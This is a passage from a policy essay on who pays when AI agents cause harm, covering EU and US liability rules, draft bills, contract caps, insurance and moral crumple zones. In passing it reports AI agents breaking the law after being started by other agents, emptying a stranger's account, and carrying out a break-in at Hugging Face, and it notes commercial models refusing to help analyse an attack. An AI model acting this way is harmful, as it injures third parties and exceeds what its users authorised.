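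A developer can also escape liability by showing that the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. Member states may remove this defence. The defence could matter a great deal for AI, because developers will say that nobody could have predicted what a model did. It is much weaker for a missing stop function, because a simple test would reveal the defect.

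In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed AI liability directive that would have made it easier to sue over fault. Contracts and national law therefore still govern financial losses like the building firm's.

### American rules and drafts

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing in a lawsuit that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mukherjee and Chang describe why this argument tempts defendants. When a user gives an agent a general instruction and it starts other agents, one of which breaks the law, that agent's independence hides the human decisions that led to the violation.

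AB 316 doesn't create a new right to compensation, so the plaintiff still has to prove every part of an ordinary claim. The defendant can still contest causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or blame someone else. A developer can't argue that the agent did it by itself, but it can argue that it couldn't have foreseen what the agent would do, which is nearly as good a defense. The law applies equally to developers and users, so it doesn't decide which of them should pay.

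The draft SAFE AI Act would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. That description fits the break-in at Hugging Face well but the building firm's losses badly, because the firm is a customer, not a third party. A stranger whose account the agent emptied could qualify as a third party.

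The bill is at an early stage, and its liability rule could easily change or disappear before a vote. When the sponsors released an outline on 19 November, they emphasised civil penalties and emergency powers and said they were still seeking comments (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Targeted News Service carried the announcement of the draft text on 2 December.

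Other proposals divide the cost differently. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). A Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would apply product liability law to AI. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* explains that a deployer might be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the money from the developer. This protects victims, but the deployer bears the cost if the developer is bankrupt.

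The Future of Life Institute (2026), a group that campaigns on AI risks, has published two model bills for American states. The first would make the largest developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, even if a model acted unexpectedly or autonomously, and would exempt deployers. The second would let courts hold developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, with shares that reflect what each contributed, and would make human control mechanisms a factor in deciding whether a model is defective. The second bill deals better with the objection about permissions, because a deployer that removes a sensible cap could still be held liable.

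Some bills would reduce developers' liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would protect a developer from liability for critical harms if the developer hadn't caused them intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Critical harms are disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage, so the bill wouldn't affect the €10 million loss in the earlier example. But it would protect developers from liability for the largest losses, even when their ordinary carelessness led to the disaster. The federal RISE Act would set stricter conditions. VentureBeat reports that developers would lose their protection unless they published known failure modes and updated their documentation within 30 days of discovering a new flaw.

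The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, argues that making developers liable for severe harms, without a blanket exemption, would create consequences for neglecting their other duties. A published list of flaws helps victims mainly if they can sue over a flaw that the developer listed but never fixed.

### How the cost moves back

While legislators debate these rules, standard contracts mostly shift costs away from developers. OpenAI's US terms of use from December 2024 capped its liability at $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous twelve months, whichever was greater. A customer paying $20 a month could recover at most $240, however much money an agent had lost them.

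Such a cap doesn't bind a stranger who never agreed to it. But the same terms required business customers to indemnify OpenAI against other people's claims arising from the customers' use of the service. If a stranger won damages from OpenAI over the building firm's agent, OpenAI could try to recover the money from the builder. Both of the Future of Life Institute's model bills would void contracts that shift a large developer's liability in this way.

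In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability cover. A deployer whose policy includes such a clause bears the loss itself unless it buys separate cover. The exclusions might still move some of the cost to developers, if firms that lose their cover refuse to buy agents whose developers won't share the risk.

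Blame can also fall on an employee. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases where someone bears the blame for the failure of an automated system they barely controlled. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argues that the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and its maker.

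A crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 partly fits this description. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the car's original emergency braking while its own system was driving. The safety driver was looking at a phone and later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors declined to charge Uber, but it settled with Herzberg's family. The driver was clearly at fault, but Uber had given one person the tedious job of watching for rare mistakes by a system it knew was unfinished.

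The building firm could do the same to its bookkeeper. If the agent proposes 20 payments a minute and the bookkeeper must approve each one, the bookkeeper has three seconds per payment. The approvals would look like careful supervision in the log, and after a loss both the vendor and the firm could blame the bookkeeper. Courts and insurers should give little weight to a human check unless the person had the time, the information and the power to refuse.

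### What insurance can add

Liability insurance can weaken or strengthen a developer's incentive to be careful. Full cover weakens it, a problem that economists call moral hazard. But an insurer wants to avoid paying claims, so it may inspect the developer, set conditions or charge less for safer products.

In the earlier example, a €10 million loss with a 4% chance costs an insurer €400,000 on average. With the stop mechanism, the average falls to €100,000. Leaving aside the insurer's expenses and profit, a developer that installed the mechanism would save €300,000 in premiums, the same amount it would save on average if it bore the whole loss itself. If the insurer can't tell a good stop mechanism from a bad one and charges everyone €400,000, the developer saves nothing.

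Trout asks when the insurer's efforts to reduce risk outweigh the moral hazard. Insurers have sometimes enforced safety codes, paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter rules. They have also underpriced risks to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information. Trout expects insurance to help most with catastrophes that harm outsiders, where market pressure is weak and overconfident founders tend to ignore unlikely events. Insurers are more used to considering such events, partly because regulators require them to. European rules, for example, require an insurer to hold enough capital to survive a year with 99.5% confidence.

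Insurers may not be able to price an AI catastrophe accurately. If five large developers each had a 1% chance of causing one in a given year, insurers would see one about every 20 years, and the technology would have changed completely in between. They would have to rely on inspections and expert judgement instead of past claims.

Trout therefore recommends a narrow requirement that a few major developers insure against catastrophic risks through one specialised insurer, ideally a mutual that they own together. Each would then have a reason to watch the others, since one developer's disaster would raise everyone's costs. A developer couldn't meet the requirement with an insurer that it alone owned, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so the paper's enthusiasm for insurance warrants some skepticism, but Trout also argues that the market won't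 produce this arrangement by itself.

LawAI, a research institute, suggests in *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* that lawmakers combine strict liability for some AI harms with compulsory insurance for certain uses. For uninsurable catastrophes, it suggests expanding punitive damages. Courts would presumably have to award these after smaller failures that could have become catastrophes, because a company bankrupted by a catastrophe couldn't pay them.

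### Losses no developer can cover

A firm can't lose more than it owns. If the developer in the example has only €2 million, full liability for a €10 million loss makes it worth spending

0.03 × €2,000,000 = €60,000

on prevention, so it still won't build the €100,000 mechanism. Compulsory insurance would solve this if the insurer charged €300,000 less for an agent that had one. Trout finds little sign that the major AI developers are too poor to pay ordinary claims, so the problem mostly concerns smaller vendors and extreme disasters. No insurer could cover the worst of those, and governments have to prevent them directly, by testing models before release and being able to stop them afterwards.

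Greater liability also makes secrecy more profitable. Suppose the law makes a wealthy developer liable for the entire loss, and investigators trace 80% of failures to their source. The developer could either build the mechanism or spend €20,000 to make its records so confusing that investigators trace only 20%.

| Choice | Spending | Expected payments to victims | Total cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
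| Do nothing | €0 | €320,000 | €320,000 |
| Build the mechanism | €100,000 | €80,000 | €180,000 |
| Hide the evidence | €20,000 | €80,000 | €100,000 |

Hiding the evidence of a failure is the cheapest way for a developer to avoid paying for it, but it prevents no failures. Records outside the developer's control make evidence harder to hide, as do rules like the EU's presumption against companies that withhold it. Rules can also reward honesty, as in aviation, where American pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, unless it was a crime or caused an accident. A similar rule could spare developers fines for failures they report promptly, while still letting victims claim compensation.

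Fixed costs are hardest on small developers. A €100,000 mechanism costs €1 per customer for a company with 100,000 customers and €10,000 per customer for one with ten. Small vendors could use a stop function supplied by a larger platform, or sell agents with payment limits tight enough to make an expensive mechanism unnecessary. The EU directive gives them some relief by letting a manufacturer that builds a small company's software into its product waive its right to recover damages from that company.

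Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are harder to fit into this scheme because their developers can't switch off a copy, patch it or see what permissions someone has given it. The EU directive exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. The Future of Life Institute would instead hold a large developer strictly liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from an open-weight model, or from any version derived from it, for five years after release.

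A developer that knows it can't recall a model has good reason to test it more thoroughly before release. But five years of liability for other people's modifications might lead developers to stop releasing such models, and Hugging Face relied on one to analyse the July attack when commercial models refused. For ordinary losses such as duplicate payments, it makes more sense to hold the company that turned the model into a payment agent responsible, since that company chose the agent's tools and could have built in a way to stop it.
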